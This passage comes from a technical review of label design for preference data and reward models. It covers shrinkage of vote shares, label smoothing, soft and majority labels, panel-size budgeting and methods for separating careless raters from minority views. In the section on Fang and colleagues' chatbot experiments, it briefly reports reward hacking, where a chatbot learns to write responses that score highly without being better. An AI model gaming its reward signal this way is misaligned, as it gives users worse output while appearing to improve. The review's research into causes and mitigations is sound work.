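Kohli reports that the full panel's shares vary between test pairs with a variance of 0.247, summed over the three answers. If the answers are equally common overall, a single vote has a total variance of 0.667, so the intraclass correlation ρ is about 0.37 and the Beta-binomial rule gives a prior strength M of about 1.7 votes. If some answers are more common than others, the best strength for shrinking toward equal shares is somewhat lower.

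The same variances give the expected squared error of the labels themselves. The table compares this error with the KL of the trained models.

| Imaginary votes | Label error, 3 raters | Model KL, 3 raters | Model KL, 5 raters | Model KL, 10 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw) | 0.14 | 0.160 | 0.152 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.159 | 0.149 | 0.137 |
| 1.5 | 0.09 | 0.173 | 0.154 | 0.138 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.209 | 0.176 | 0.145 |

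With three raters, adding one imaginary vote made the labels about a third more accurate but left the model's KL almost unchanged. Adding three imaginary votes improved the labels nearly as much but raised the model's KL from 0.160 to 0.209. A prior strength of 1.5, the closest tested to the rule's value, also did worse than no shrinkage.

The correlation with human disagreement follows a similar pattern. With three raters, it was 0.552 for raw votes, 0.575 with one imaginary vote added, 0.543 with 1.5 and 0.525 with three. The rise to 0.575 is not statistically significant. Shrinkage could do little to raise the correlation, because it does not change the order of labels from panels of equal size.

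### Why the rule advised too much

The rule minimises the error of each label on its own, but the model had already averaged away much of the noise across pairs, so shrinkage mostly added bias. Suppose 90% of people choose one answer and 5% choose each of the other two. With three raters and three imaginary votes, the average target for the popular answer is only 62%, and a model that learned these targets perfectly would have a KL of 0.21 on that pair. With one imaginary vote, the average target is 76% and the KL is 0.07.

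This also explains why shrinkage helped most with ten raters, where the labels needed it least. One imaginary vote reduces the expected label error there by only about an eighth, but it lowered the model's KL from 0.150 to 0.137, almost as low as with 100 raters. The bias is small with ten raters, and the imaginary vote also prevents targets of exactly zero. Such targets can teach a model to give almost no probability to an answer that a few people would choose, which KL penalises heavily. Kohli adds that the smoothed targets may also have acted as ordinary regularisation.

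The gain from smoothing at ten raters is statistically significant but probably overstated. Models trained on raw votes from ten raters averaged 0.144 over five starting points, so the 0.150 for raw votes in the smoothing experiment seems to come from an unlucky starting point.

With three raters, raw votes and one imaginary vote performed about equally, so the best strength could be around half a vote, which Kohli did not test. For a model that gives weight h to an item's own label, the best strength is h²M, so with M = 1.7, half a vote corresponds to an h of about one half. That is plausible for a model trained for five passes over a small dataset, but four noisy results are too few to estimate h precisely.

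Kohli's setup may also have made shrinkage look less useful than it would be in practice. Training kept the version of the model with the lowest loss on 467 validation pairs, which always had all 100 votes. A developer whose validation data also has only three votes per item would choose the stopping point less reliably, and the model might fit more of the noise.

A developer can also shrink the predictions instead of the labels. For models trained on all 100 votes, Kohli divided the scores by a single number chosen on the validation pairs, which was between 1.16 and 1.26 in a repeat of the experiment. This lowered KL from 0.135 to 0.127. With a reward model, the developer would similarly divide every margin by one number after training. This needs no assumption about how population shares vary, and the developer can choose the number using raw votes on comparisons held out from training.

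### Smoothing every majority label equally

Ordinary label smoothing requires no data beyond the majority answer. Kohli tested it at five strengths, spreading between 5% and 50% of the target's probability equally among the three answers. The lowest KL with smoothing was 0.175, compared with 0.226 for unsmoothed majority labels and 0.136 for the full vote shares. The correlation with human disagreement stayed between 0.446 and 0.489 at every strength, compared with 0.643 for vote shares.

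Dividing the test pairs into thirds by how much people disagreed shows where smoothing fails. The table gives the KL for each third.

| Training labels | Least contested | Middle | Most contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Majority, 30% smoothing | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Majority, 50% smoothing | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Vote shares | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

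Heavy smoothing does well on the most contested pairs because their true shares are fairly even, but its error on clear pairs is more than twice that of vote shares. Vote shares kept their advantage when Kohli trained on 80 of the raters and tested against the other 20, and when RoBERTa replaced DeBERTa as the language model.

This result counts against smoothing majority labels, but not against shrinking vote shares, which still distinguish a 3–0 vote from a 2–1 vote. It also doesn't rule out smoothing when each comparison has only one vote, because single votes taken together still contain information about the split.

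In *B-Pref*, an older paper, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) tested label smoothing against simulated mistakes. They trained simulated robots using preferences between short clips of the robots' movements. A program acted as the rater and reversed 10% of its answers at random. On a walking task with 500 comparisons, replacing targets of 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05 brought only marginal gains. Two independent votes from such a rater would agree 82% of the time, so the Beta-binomial rule would have set the target at 0.82, which is much stronger smoothing than the test used. Any disagreement between votes would also have come from random errors, so there were no differences of opinion to preserve.

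### Rotating the votes during training

*Same Target, Different Basins* trained image models for much longer, making 200 passes from scratch over 10,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10H, a dataset with many human labels per image. One group of models trained on each image's vote share. Another trained on a single vote per image, moving to the next vote on each pass. The table gives the cross-entropy against the full set of human labels, where lower is better.

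| Votes per image | Vote share | One vote at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.524 |

With the complete human labels, majority voting scored 0.728 and label smoothing 0.626, so five raw votes per image again did better than a majority label based on many more votes. The advantage of rotating the votes appeared at every panel size, but it is less certain because each result averages only five runs and none of the differences remains significant after correction for multiple tests.

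How often the votes change seems to matter a great deal. The cross-entropy was 0.503 when the researchers drew a new vote from the full set of labels on every pass, 0.605 when they kept each vote for 10 passes, and 0.669 when they kept it for 50. Keeping each vote longer also means the network sees fewer votes, only four per image in the 50-pass case. But rotating five votes per image gave 0.565, so the network was probably memorising the votes it saw for 50 passes in a row. The experiment did not include shrunken vote shares, so it cannot show whether shrinkage would work as well as rotating the votes.

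### Soft and majority labels in reward models

Fang and colleagues compared reward models trained on vote shares with ones trained on majority labels. They trained Bradley–Terry models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on human votes from MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They also used PersonalLLM, whose votes come from ten existing reward models.

The table shows results on RewardBench, which has one correct choice for each pair. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the correct answer. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

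| Training data | Model size | Accuracy, vote share | Accuracy, majority | Brier, vote share | Brier, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 1B | 44.7% | 58.6% | 0.264 | 0.310 |
| MultiPref | 3B | 71.7% | 75.9% | 0.209 | 0.194 |
| MultiPref | 8B | 72.6% | 69.0% | 0.203 | 0.244 |
| HelpSteer2 | 1B | 72.2% | 73.5% | 0.204 | 0.198 |
| HelpSteer2 | 8B | 87.1% | 85.1% | 0.130 | 0.141 |
| HelpSteer3 | 1B | 69.1% | 64.8% | 0.222 | 0.252 |
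| HelpSteer3 | 3B | 79.4% | 77.7% | 0.169 | 0.178 |
| PersonalLLM | 1B | 71.3% | 68.6% | 0.239 | 0.270 |

Neither majority labels nor vote shares consistently produce more accurate models. On MultiPref, majority labels gave better accuracy for the two smaller models but worse accuracy for the largest. The published results don't include error ranges, and the smallest model trained on MultiPref vote shares did worse than random guessing, so differences of a few points may well be chance. Accuracy is also a poor test of soft labels, because a model can pick the right response without correctly predicting how many people would agree.

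Training on vote shares gave better Brier scores than training on majority labels in six of the eight rows. The difference was often larger on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. There the 8B models trained on MultiPref had similar accuracy, 60.4% with vote shares and 59.9% with majority labels, but their cross-entropies were 0.663 and 0.911. Always predicting 50% would score 0.693, so the majority-trained model's probabilities were less accurate than a constant 50%, even though its choices were better than chance. HelpSteer2 was an exception, with an 8B cross-entropy of 0.732 for vote shares and 0.669 for majority labels.

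### What the chatbots did with the rewards

Fang and colleagues then used the 3B reward models trained on MultiPref to improve a small chatbot. They evaluated the results on 500 prompts using a larger reward model, UltraRM-13b.

The researchers first had the chatbot write up to 64 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. The reward models trained on vote shares and on majority labels performed about equally. Next they trained the chatbot by reinforcement learning. With the majority-trained reward model, response quality soon began to fall, which the researchers attribute to reward hacking, where a chatbot learns to write responses that score highly without being better. The majority-trained model had the higher RewardBench accuracy, 75.9% against 71.7%.

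The size of the margins could explain both results. Choosing the best of several responses depends only on their order, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart their scores are. Fang and colleagues confirm that majority labels produced wider margins, as theory predicts. They used the same penalty strength for every kind of label in reinforcement learning, so the majority-trained reward model had a stronger influence on the chatbot. A stronger penalty might have prevented much of the decline. The experiment shows that majority labels are riskier at a given penalty strength, but no one has yet tested whether they still produce a worse chatbot when the penalty is tuned separately for each kind of label.

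### A variance for each response

Fang and colleagues also tested a Gaussian reward model. Like the model of Zhang and colleagues, it predicts a mean reward r and a standard deviation s for each response. The probability that a rater prefers the first response is

P(first) = Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Preferences alone cannot determine these values. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the probabilities unchanged, as does adding a constant to every mean. Zhang and colleagues avoid the doubling problem because the boundaries between their graded answers are fixed. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, the plain Gaussian model did about as well as Bradley–Terry overall, and its chatbot also declined during reinforcement learning, even though it learned from vote shares.

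Their solution adds two anchors, which are fixed quality thresholds, and labels whether each response exceeds each one. For example, with thresholds at −1 and 1, if a response has an 84% chance of exceeding the first and a 16% chance of exceeding the second, its quality must have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. The two probabilities together determine both the mean and the standard deviation.

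The anchor labels came from an existing reward model, Skywork, or from one of two DeepSeek language models acting as judges. With the 3B model trained on MultiPref, RewardBench accuracy rose to between 78.4% and 82.1%, depending on which model supplied the labels. The chatbot's performance remained stable during reinforcement learning. Subtracting part of the standard deviation from the mean when choosing among several responses improved the results further.

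But the anchors also bring in outside knowledge. Skywork scores 93.1% on RewardBench by itself, and none of the competing models received its judgments. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning from a stronger model rather than from representing disagreement better. Training a model without a variance on the same anchor labels would help separate these effects.

### When the chatbot learns from soft labels directly

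*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* found a case where models trained on soft labels predicted preferences well but wrote worse text. The researchers trained chatbots with DPO, using a language model's stated probabilities as the soft labels. On a dataset of everyday plans, they compared the chatbots' plans with those of two stronger models. The language model that supplied the labels also judged which plans were better.

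| Training method | Wins against PaLM 2-L | Wins against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with hard labels | 83.2% | 66.2% |
| DPO with soft targets | 76.0% | 35.7% |
| Geometric averaging | 85.5% | 72.4% |

The chatbot trained on soft targets was still best on average at predicting which of two plans the judge would prefer. The chatbot trained on hard labels predicted 94.0% of choices correctly on familiar kinds of pairs but only 61.6% when one plan came from GPT-4.

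The researchers blame a mismatch between modelling preferences and writing text. Suppose the original chatbot is five times as likely to write a mediocre plan as a good one, and 75% of raters prefer the good one. With β = 1, a soft target of 0.75 triples the odds of the good plan, so the mediocre plan is still more likely. Training on a hard label keeps raising those odds until the good plan is more likely.

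Geometric averaging multiplies the margin inside the loss by 2s − 1, where s is the soft label. A label of 0.5 then has no effect, and a label of 0.75 counts half as much as a label of 1. For any label above 0.5, the loss is still lowest at an infinite margin, so this method reduces the influence of near-ties without teaching the chatbot how close they are. That suits a test that counts wins, because a chatbot wins most often by writing what the judge usually prefers. It is less suitable for a developer who wants to reproduce the division of opinion.

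### The missing test

No one appears to have published an experiment comparing a preference reward model trained on Beta-binomial targets with one trained on raw vote shares. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* applies the Beta-binomial rule to human votes, but only to score classifiers that were already trained.

The closest related work trains a model to grade steps in mathematical reasoning. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used data in which a language model had completed each partial solution 16 times, with a count of how many completions reached the right answer. The standard method trains on the fraction that succeeded. The paper instead trains the model to predict a Beta distribution for each step by maximising the Beta-binomial probability of the observed count. Unlike adding a fixed number of imaginary votes, this does not pull every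 target toward the same value.

Li and colleagues used both kinds of model to choose the best of 16 solutions. Averaged over four benchmarks, the Beta-binomial version was between 1.3 and 3.4 percentage points more accurate, depending on the underlying language model. But it also marked down solutions with many uncertain steps, which the standard version could not do, so the gain reflects both a different training loss and a different way of choosing. On a separate test of finding incorrect steps, they say only that the new method preserved the standard model's ability.

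Even raw fractions can be the wrong training target for judging steps in a math solution. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), hard labels and soft labels (the raw fractions) from eight completions performed about equally on unfiltered data, but hard labels did much better after the researchers filtered out unreliable examples. The researchers argue that a step is either correct or not, so a correct step should not get a lower label because later steps sometimes go wrong. Preferences between poems have no such right answer, so these experiments are limited evidence about how to treat human votes.

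To test shrinkage directly, a developer could train reward models with several prior strengths, including zero and one half, and score them by cross-entropy on the raw votes for new comparisons. This would not need large panels, because the score is lowest on average for a model that predicts the population shares, even with only one vote per test comparison. Each setting would need several training runs, because in Kohli's experiment, with three and five raters, adding one imaginary vote changed the results by less than the variation between runs.

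## Whether to buy more votes per comparison or more comparisons

A developer with a fixed budget can pay for a third vote on one comparison or for a new comparison. Extra votes make each vote share less noisy, so it needs less shrinkage, but the dataset then covers fewer prompts. The right balance depends on what the votes are for and how much a new comparison costs.

### The best panel size for an average

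The simplest case is estimating a single average, such as how often people prefer a new chatbot's responses to the old one's. With N comparisons and n votes on each, the variance of the estimate is proportional to

(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) / N,

where ρ is the intraclass correlation. Extra votes reduce only the second term, because the first comes from differences between comparisons.

Suppose a new comparison costs C and each vote costs V. A budget B then pays for N = B/(C + nV) comparisons, so the variance is proportional to

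(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) · (C + nV).

Multiplying this out gives two terms that depend on n. One is ρnV, which grows with n, and the other is (1 − ρ)C/n, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

n = √( (C/V) · (1 − ρ)/ρ ).

Since (1 − ρ)/ρ is the prior strength M, the best panel size is also √(M · C/V). If ρ = 0.5 and a comparison costs as much as four votes, the best panel has √4 = 2 raters. The table shows what a budget worth 1,200 votes buys in that case, for an average near 50%.

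| Raters per comparison | Comparisons | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 3.23 points |
| 2 | 200 | 3.06 points |
| 3 | 171 | 3.12 points |
| 5 | 133 | 3.35 points |

The differences are small, so a developer who uses three raters out of habit loses very little. A second vote is worth buying only if a new comparison costs more than 2/M votes, which is two votes at an agreement rate of 0.75 and eight at 0.90.

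For chatbot data, C is often low because it covers only the one-time cost of the prompt and the two responses. Reading time counts toward V, since every rater has to read both responses. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a person took between ten seconds and five minutes to judge a preference pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. Generating two short responses usually costs less than that, so one vote per comparison is often best. The exceptions are datasets where experts write the prompts or where the developer has a limited supply of real conversations.

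### Why training a model is a different problem

A reward model has to predict votes from text, which changes the calculation in two ways that pull in opposite directions.

The model can explain some of the differences between comparisons, so ρ should be the correlation that remains after accounting for the model's prediction. If the model explains half the variance in population shares, ρ falls from 0.5 to 1/3. If a comparison still costs as much as four votes, the best panel size rises from 2 to √8, or about 2.8.

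But the formula treats all comparisons as interchangeable. A new comparison may include a topic or kind of mistake that the model hasn't been trained on, and extra votes on old comparisons can't make up for that. This favours buying more comparisons, but the agreement rate isn't enough to calculate by how much.

New comparisons also have to be informative. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to the starting data barely improved the reward model, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily.

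### Earlier experiments with a fixed number of labels

Most of the evidence comes from older work on classification, where each item has a correct answer and a new item costs nothing (C = 0). In that case the formula always gives the minimum of one vote, so the setup of these experiments favours single labels.

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, proved an error bound that is lowest with one label per item if each worker is right at least 82.5% of the time. Two workers who are each right 82.5% of the time would agree on 71% of two-option questions, close to the rate among InstructGPT's training raters. The method trains a model on the labels, estimates each worker's reliability from how often the worker agrees with the model, and then retrains the model with the labels weighted by those estimates.

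They tested it on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories, using simulated workers. Only about a fifth of the workers knew the answers, and the rest guessed. One label per image still gave the lowest error for a fixed number of labels. The same was true with 1.2 million labels on a larger image collection, and with 35,000 labels from real workers on photographs of everyday objects.

A standard method that estimates workers' reliability from their agreement with one another did better with five labels per image than with one, because it needs repeat labels to make those estimates. So the advantage of single labels depends partly on having a model that can be used to check the workers. With preferences, such a check could also underrate a reliable rater with unusual tastes.

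In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) used real disagreement between people. They allocated 12,000 labels in different ways on four language tasks and trained up to three models on each. The table gives the average scores.

| Task | 12,000 items, one label | 4,000 items, majority of three | 10,000 items, 1,000 of them relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
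| Sentence inference | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 |
| Question answering | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 |

Single labels beat the majority of three in all 11 combinations of task and model. The standard deviation of scores between training runs was about 0.5 points on the first two tasks, 1.5 on sentiment and 4.5 on question answering. The average gap is two to four times this standard deviation on the first two tasks, about equal to it on sentiment and well below it on question answering. The researchers did not test vote shares, which might have made better use of the repeat labels.

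For the last column, the researchers labelled 10,000 items once, trained a model, and bought two more labels for each of the 1,000 items that the model fitted worst. Scores were lower on every task when they chose the 1,000 items at random instead.

With preferences, this kind of targeting would bias the vote shares. If 70% of people prefer the first response and the developer buys two more votes only when the first vote goes against it, its average vote share is 84%. As with panels that stop early, counting every vote as its own training example removes the bias.

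When labels are very noisy, extra votes on existing comparisons can be more valuable than new comparisons. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) added controlled amounts of noise to images of handwritten digits and found that relabelling old examples became more valuable than adding new ones as the noise increased.

Lalor, Wu and Yu (2017), in *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference*, report another exception. They added 180,000 labels to a training set of about 550,000 sentence pairs, either as vote shares from 1,000 labels on each of 180 pairs or as single labels on 180,000 new pairs. For each of three models, the best way of using the vote shares beat the new pairs by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points. But the best way differed between models, and the new pairs were at a disadvantage because they came from a different dataset than the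 test pairs. In a follow-up with one of the models, 20 labels per pair worked just as well as 1,000.

### What a second vote adds

Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) measured the value of extra votes directly in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*. They took conversations in which three people had labelled the emotion in each utterance, hid one person's label, and predicted it from none, one or both of the others. The table shows how much each vote reduced the prediction loss, in nats (units of the natural logarithm).

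| Dataset | First vote | Second vote |
|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 0.583 | 0.221 |
| M3ED | 0.578 | 0.184 |
| EmoWOZ | 0.180 | 0.069 |

On IEMOCAP, the first vote multiplied the typical probability given to the hidden label by about 1.8, and the second multiplied it by a further 1.25. In all three datasets, the second vote was worth 32% to 38% as much as the first. The Beta-binomial rule predicts a similar decline for preferences. At an agreement rate of 0.75, the first three votes on a comparison reduce the loss by 0.131, 0.051 and 0.028.

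A second experiment compared spreading votes evenly over all utterances with buying three votes on some and none on the rest. It tested five budgets on each of three datasets, from an average of half a vote per utterance to two and a half. Even spreading had the lower loss in all 15 settings, and the difference was significant in 14. With an average of one vote per utterance, its loss was lower by 0.341 nats on IEMOCAP and 0.042 nats on EmoWOZ.

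This experiment measured how well the votes on one utterance predicted the votes on the next, and it counted every utterance, including those with no votes. The results therefore support giving every comparison one vote before giving any a second when the developer needs an estimate for all of them. The experiment did not test how to collect training data, because the forecasting models were already trained and only their inputs changed.

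Wen and colleagues also trained a policy to predict which utterances would benefit most from extra votes. It did better than spreading votes evenly at every budget on IEMOCAP and M3ED, but at no budget on EmoWOZ, where its features carried almost no information about individual utterances. Simpler rules that assigned votes to the most uncertain utterances helped little or not at all, and some made predictions on M3ED clearly worse.

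### One vote or five on each text

*Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) studies regressions that combine a language model's labels with a limited number of human ones. A social scientist might use one to ask whether opinionated sentences are more common in some news outlets than in others. In simulations with three categories, the paper compares collecting one vote per text with collecting five votes on each of a fifth as many texts and using the category with the most votes as the label.

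Using only 500 human judgments, the typical error in the regression coefficients was 3.75 percentage points for 500 texts with one vote each, and 8.24 points for 100 texts with five votes each. Adding the language model's probabilities lowered each error by at most about 8%.

Wang and Li warn that the two designs estimate different things. One vote per text estimates how the share of people choosing a category changes, while five votes per text estimate how often that category wins. For example, one of the true coefficients is 0.18 with one vote and about 0.25 with five.

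Much of the extra error comes from reducing five votes to a single winner. The winner is still an all-or-nothing label, so it varies from text to text about as much as a single vote does, and having a fifth as many texts multiplies the error by about √5, or 2.24. If the five-vote design had used vote shares, it would have estimated the same quantity as the one-vote design. Under the simulation's settings, its error would have been about 4.3 points, only 14% more than with single votes. The majority labels in *Clean or Annotate* probably also made repeat votes look worse than they are.

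### Votes for a test set

A developer who only wants to know which of two models is better should also prefer single votes. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that with a fixed number of noisy labels, the best way to identify the more accurate of two classifiers is to collect one label each for more items instead of taking a majority vote on fewer.

For example, suppose two reward models disagree on a set of comparisons, and the better one picks the population's favourite in 60% of them. Each vote matches the favourite with probability 0.8. With one vote on each of 900 comparisons, the better model should win 56% of the votes, which is 3.6 standard errors above one half. With the same 900 votes spread over 300 comparisons, three on each, it should win 57.9% of the majorities, which is 2.8 standard errors above one half.

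The single-vote test set must be three times as large to have this advantage, so the result does not help a developer who has run out of suitable prompts. It also applies to ranking models, not to measuring their accuracy, because a model that always picks the favourite would score only 80% on these single votes.

### The gap in the evidence on preferences

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the number of raters per preference comparison at a fixed cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the choice of comparisons and raters as a problem of experimental design but does not give a number of raters per comparison.

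*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) examines a related choice, how many candidate responses a person picks the best from, and recommends more candidates per comparison when human labels are scarce. That advice relies partly on the assumption that finding the best of N responses takes about log₂ N pairwise judgments. A knockout tournament has that many rounds but needs N − 1 judgments, so finding the best of eight responses takes seven judgments instead of three. Adding candidates therefore takes more effort than the paper assumes.

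A researcher could test this trade-off cheaply with MultiPref, which has four votes per comparison. Kaufmann and colleagues kept only one of the four to imitate how developers usually collect RLHF data. The same 10,461 votes could cover all the comparisons with one vote each, about 5,230 with two, or about 2,615 with four. Training a model on every vote in each design and scoring it on held-out votes would show which design works best when adding a comparison costs nothing beyond its votes. Repeating the test with fewer comparisons in the one-vote and two-vote designs would show how the answer changes when each comparison has its own cost.

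### When votes can replace shrinkage, and when they have to set it

For a single label, the value of shrinkage has an exact price in votes. The expected squared error of a raw vote share is v/n, where v is the average of p(1 − p). Shrinking with the right M multiplies this by n/(n + M), which leaves

v / (n + M).

That is the error of a raw share from n + M votes, so correct shrinkage improves the estimates as much as M extra votes on every comparison would. With 10,000 comparisons and M = 1, that is 10,000 votes, which would cost between $1,000 and $7,000 at the prices in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. The saving applies to estimates of how people divide on each comparison. Shrinkage helps a reward model less, because the model already pools votes across comparisons.

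Buying more votes can replace shrinkage when a few comparisons matter individually, such as test questions on a disputed safety policy. With 20 votes per comparison and M = 1, shrinkage moves a label less than 5% of the way to one half, so the developer can skip it. Buying that many votes for every comparison in a training set would rarely be worth the money.

Other votes have no substitute. Single votes cannot reveal M, so a developer who wants to shrink needs second votes on a random sample.

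Collecting these second votes takes little away from training, because they also help to train the model. Suppose a developer can collect 10,000 votes and comparisons are free. If 1,000 of the votes are second votes, the dataset has 9,000 comparisons. If ρ is 1/3 after accounting for the model's prediction, two votes on one comparison are worth 1.5 votes on separate ones, so the whole dataset is worth about 9,500 separate votes. Measuring M therefore reduces the effective amount of training data by about 5%.

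## Whether a dissenting vote is a mistake or a minority view

Suppose everyone prefers the first response but each rater clicks the wrong button 20% of the time, or suppose 20% of people prefer the second response and everyone votes correctly. Either way, each vote has a 20% chance of going to the second response, so a panel of three splits 2–1 for the first 38.4% of the time. Even a panel of 100 could not distinguish the two cases, because it would split about 80–20 in both.

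Collecting more votes on a comparison shows how common dissent is, but not whether it comes from mistakes or a minority view. Finding the cause requires looking at how the same raters vote on other comparisons, reading the reasons they give, or asking them to vote again. A rater who accidentally picks the wrong response 20% of the time repeats an earlier choice only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, while a rater with a settled minority view always repeats it.

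### One true answer and a score for each rater

The standard model for finding unreliable raters dates from 1979 and carries the names of its inventors, Dawid and Skene. It assumes that each item has one true answer and that each rater has fixed error rates. As Chew, Eckman and colleagues explain in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), it estimates the answers and the raters' reliability together:

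1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at each answer.
2. Calculate how often each rater matches those answers.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to the more accurate raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

When the two responses are interchangeable, a rater's error rates reduce to a single accuracy, a. Each of that rater's votes then adds ln(a/(1 − a)) to the log-odds that the response the rater chose is the better one.

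Suppose ten raters judge the same few hundred comparisons. Eight share the same preferences. The other two agree with the eight on 60% of comparisons and prefer the opposite response on the other 40%. Each rater mistakenly votes against their own preference 10% of the time. The model treats the preferences of the eight as the true answers, so it estimates their accuracy at 90% and that of the other two at 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%. A majority rater's vote then counts for 2.20 and a minority rater's for 0.32, so it would take seven minority raters voting together to outweigh one majority rater.

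A careless rater who shares the majority's preferences but makes mistakes 42% of the time would also score 58%. The two kinds of rater still vote differently in other ways.

| How often the rater agrees with | Minority rater (10% slips) | Careless rater (42% slips) |
|---|---|---|
| A majority rater | 56% | 56% |
| Another rater of the same kind | 82% | 51% |
| Their own earlier vote | 82% | 51% |

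The Dawid–Skene model assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed, so it doesn't use the second row. If two people keep dissenting on the same comparisons, the model treats this as a coincidence. The third row requires repeat votes, which most datasets don't have.

Filters built on the same idea also have trouble with real raters. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three of them on data where separate quality checks had identified the spammers. The spammers were 19 of 123 raters in part of the DICES safety data and 40 of 207 people in a survey of crowd workers. One filter was MACE, which is related to the Dawid–Skene model and estimates how often each rater answers carefully. The other two score raters by how much they agree with others.

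On the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than keeping everyone. On DICES, two of the three filters were more accurate than keeping everyone, but only when they removed fewer than 10% of raters. The filters often removed people who disagreed instead of spammers, and the researchers recommend removing less than 5% of raters. Most spammers' answers looked like anyone else's, and the spammers who stood out tended to give the same answer every time instead of answering at random. In preference data, a rater who always picks the response on the left should be easier to catch, provided the developer randomises the order of the responses.

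### Separate answers for known groups

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) drops the assumption of a single true answer. Its model allows each group of raters its own answer to each item, and the developer must specify each rater's group. Each rater has some probability of answering carefully, in which case the vote equals the group's answer. Otherwise, the vote follows a pattern that the model learns for that rater. The prior on carefulness is a Beta distribution worth one imaginary vote, which assumes that most raters are careful either nearly always or hardly ever. When several members of a group dissent together, the model can change the group's answer instead of lowering its estimates of their carefulness.

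The researchers simulated 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. The raters judged 500 items, each with two possible answers and five votes. The researchers varied how often the two groups' answers differed, from never to always, and the average rate of careless votes, from zero to 25%.

Majority voting, the Dawid–Skene model and three related methods recovered the majority's answers but got more of the minority's answers wrong as the groups diverged. NUTMEG recovered most of the answers for both groups. It was less accurate for the minority, and that accuracy fell by an average of 4.22% as careless votes rose from none to 25%. Its estimates of individual raters' carefulness also correlated more strongly with the true values than MACE's did (0.81 compared with 0.58).

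Missing votes explain much of the lower accuracy, since a random panel of five contains nobody from a 20% minority about a third of the time. In a second simulation, the groups disagreed on 20% of items and 10% of votes were careless. With five votes per item, NUTMEG was 92% accurate for a minority making up 30% of raters. For a 10% minority, it would have needed more than 15 votes per item to do as well. Copying the majority's answers would already be right for the minority on 80% of these items, so 92% is less impressive than it sounds, though it removes more than half of the errors that copying would make.

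These simulations suit the model because everyone in a simulated group has the same opinion, while real groups are less uniform. *Who and What?* (2026) concludes that much of the variation in labels may come from individuals' reactions to particular items, more than from raters' backgrounds. NUTMEG cannot represent someone who sincerely disagrees with their own group, so it treats that person as careless, just as the Dawid–Skene model treats the whole minority.

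Results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues trained models to predict how different demographic groups would rate the politeness and offensiveness of texts, then tested them against the votes of new raters. On politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's labels came closer to each group's votes than models trained on majority labels, MACE labels or individual votes. The models did not differ significantly on offensiveness. The model trained on individual votes had a separate output for each rater, while NUTMEG's had one for each group, so some of the gain on politeness may come from pooling raters, as partial pooling by group does, rather than from discounting careless votes.

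### Finding groups without background data

Developers often know nothing about their raters except an anonymous ID, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that preference datasets do not reliably include even the ID. If the IDs are included, developers may be able to identify groups of raters from their votes.

Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, group raters who tend to agree with each other. They calculate Cohen's κ for each pair of raters on the items both judged, then run a standard clustering algorithm with 1 − κ as the distance between raters. In a dataset of Nigerian Pidgin posts labelled for sentiment, this sorted 11 raters into groups of three, three and five. In the example of ten raters, the two in the minority agree with each other 82% of the time and with everyone else 56% of the time, so the method could find them. Careless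 raters would not form a group, because they don't agree with one another either.

The researchers compared models trained on these groups with a model trained on majority labels, using 15 datasets in which the pool of raters was larger than the panels. Combining one model per group gave a better score on 11 of them. But the score measures agreement with the majority label, so it cannot show whether the groups preserved any minority's opinions. At least one baseline was also very weak. On the Nigerian Pidgin posts, the majority-label model scored 23.5 out of 100, about what a model would get by always answering "negative".

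Clustering works only if raters share enough comparisons. About 50 shared comparisons are enough to tell 82% agreement from 56%, because the standard errors are then about five and seven percentage points. If a developer assigns n raters at random to each of N comparisons, from a pool of R people, two raters share an average of

N · n(n − 1) / (R(R − 1))

comparisons. For the Nigerian Pidgin posts, this gives about 940. With 10,000 comparisons and three votes on each, it gives 69 for a pool of 30 raters but only 0.7 for a pool of 300. HelpSteer3-Preference used more than 6,400 raters, so two of them would share at most about 0.02 comparisons, even with five votes on each one that survived the filter. A developer with a large pool could ask everyone to judge the same 50 comparisons, at a cost of 50 votes per rater.

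### Same words, different labels

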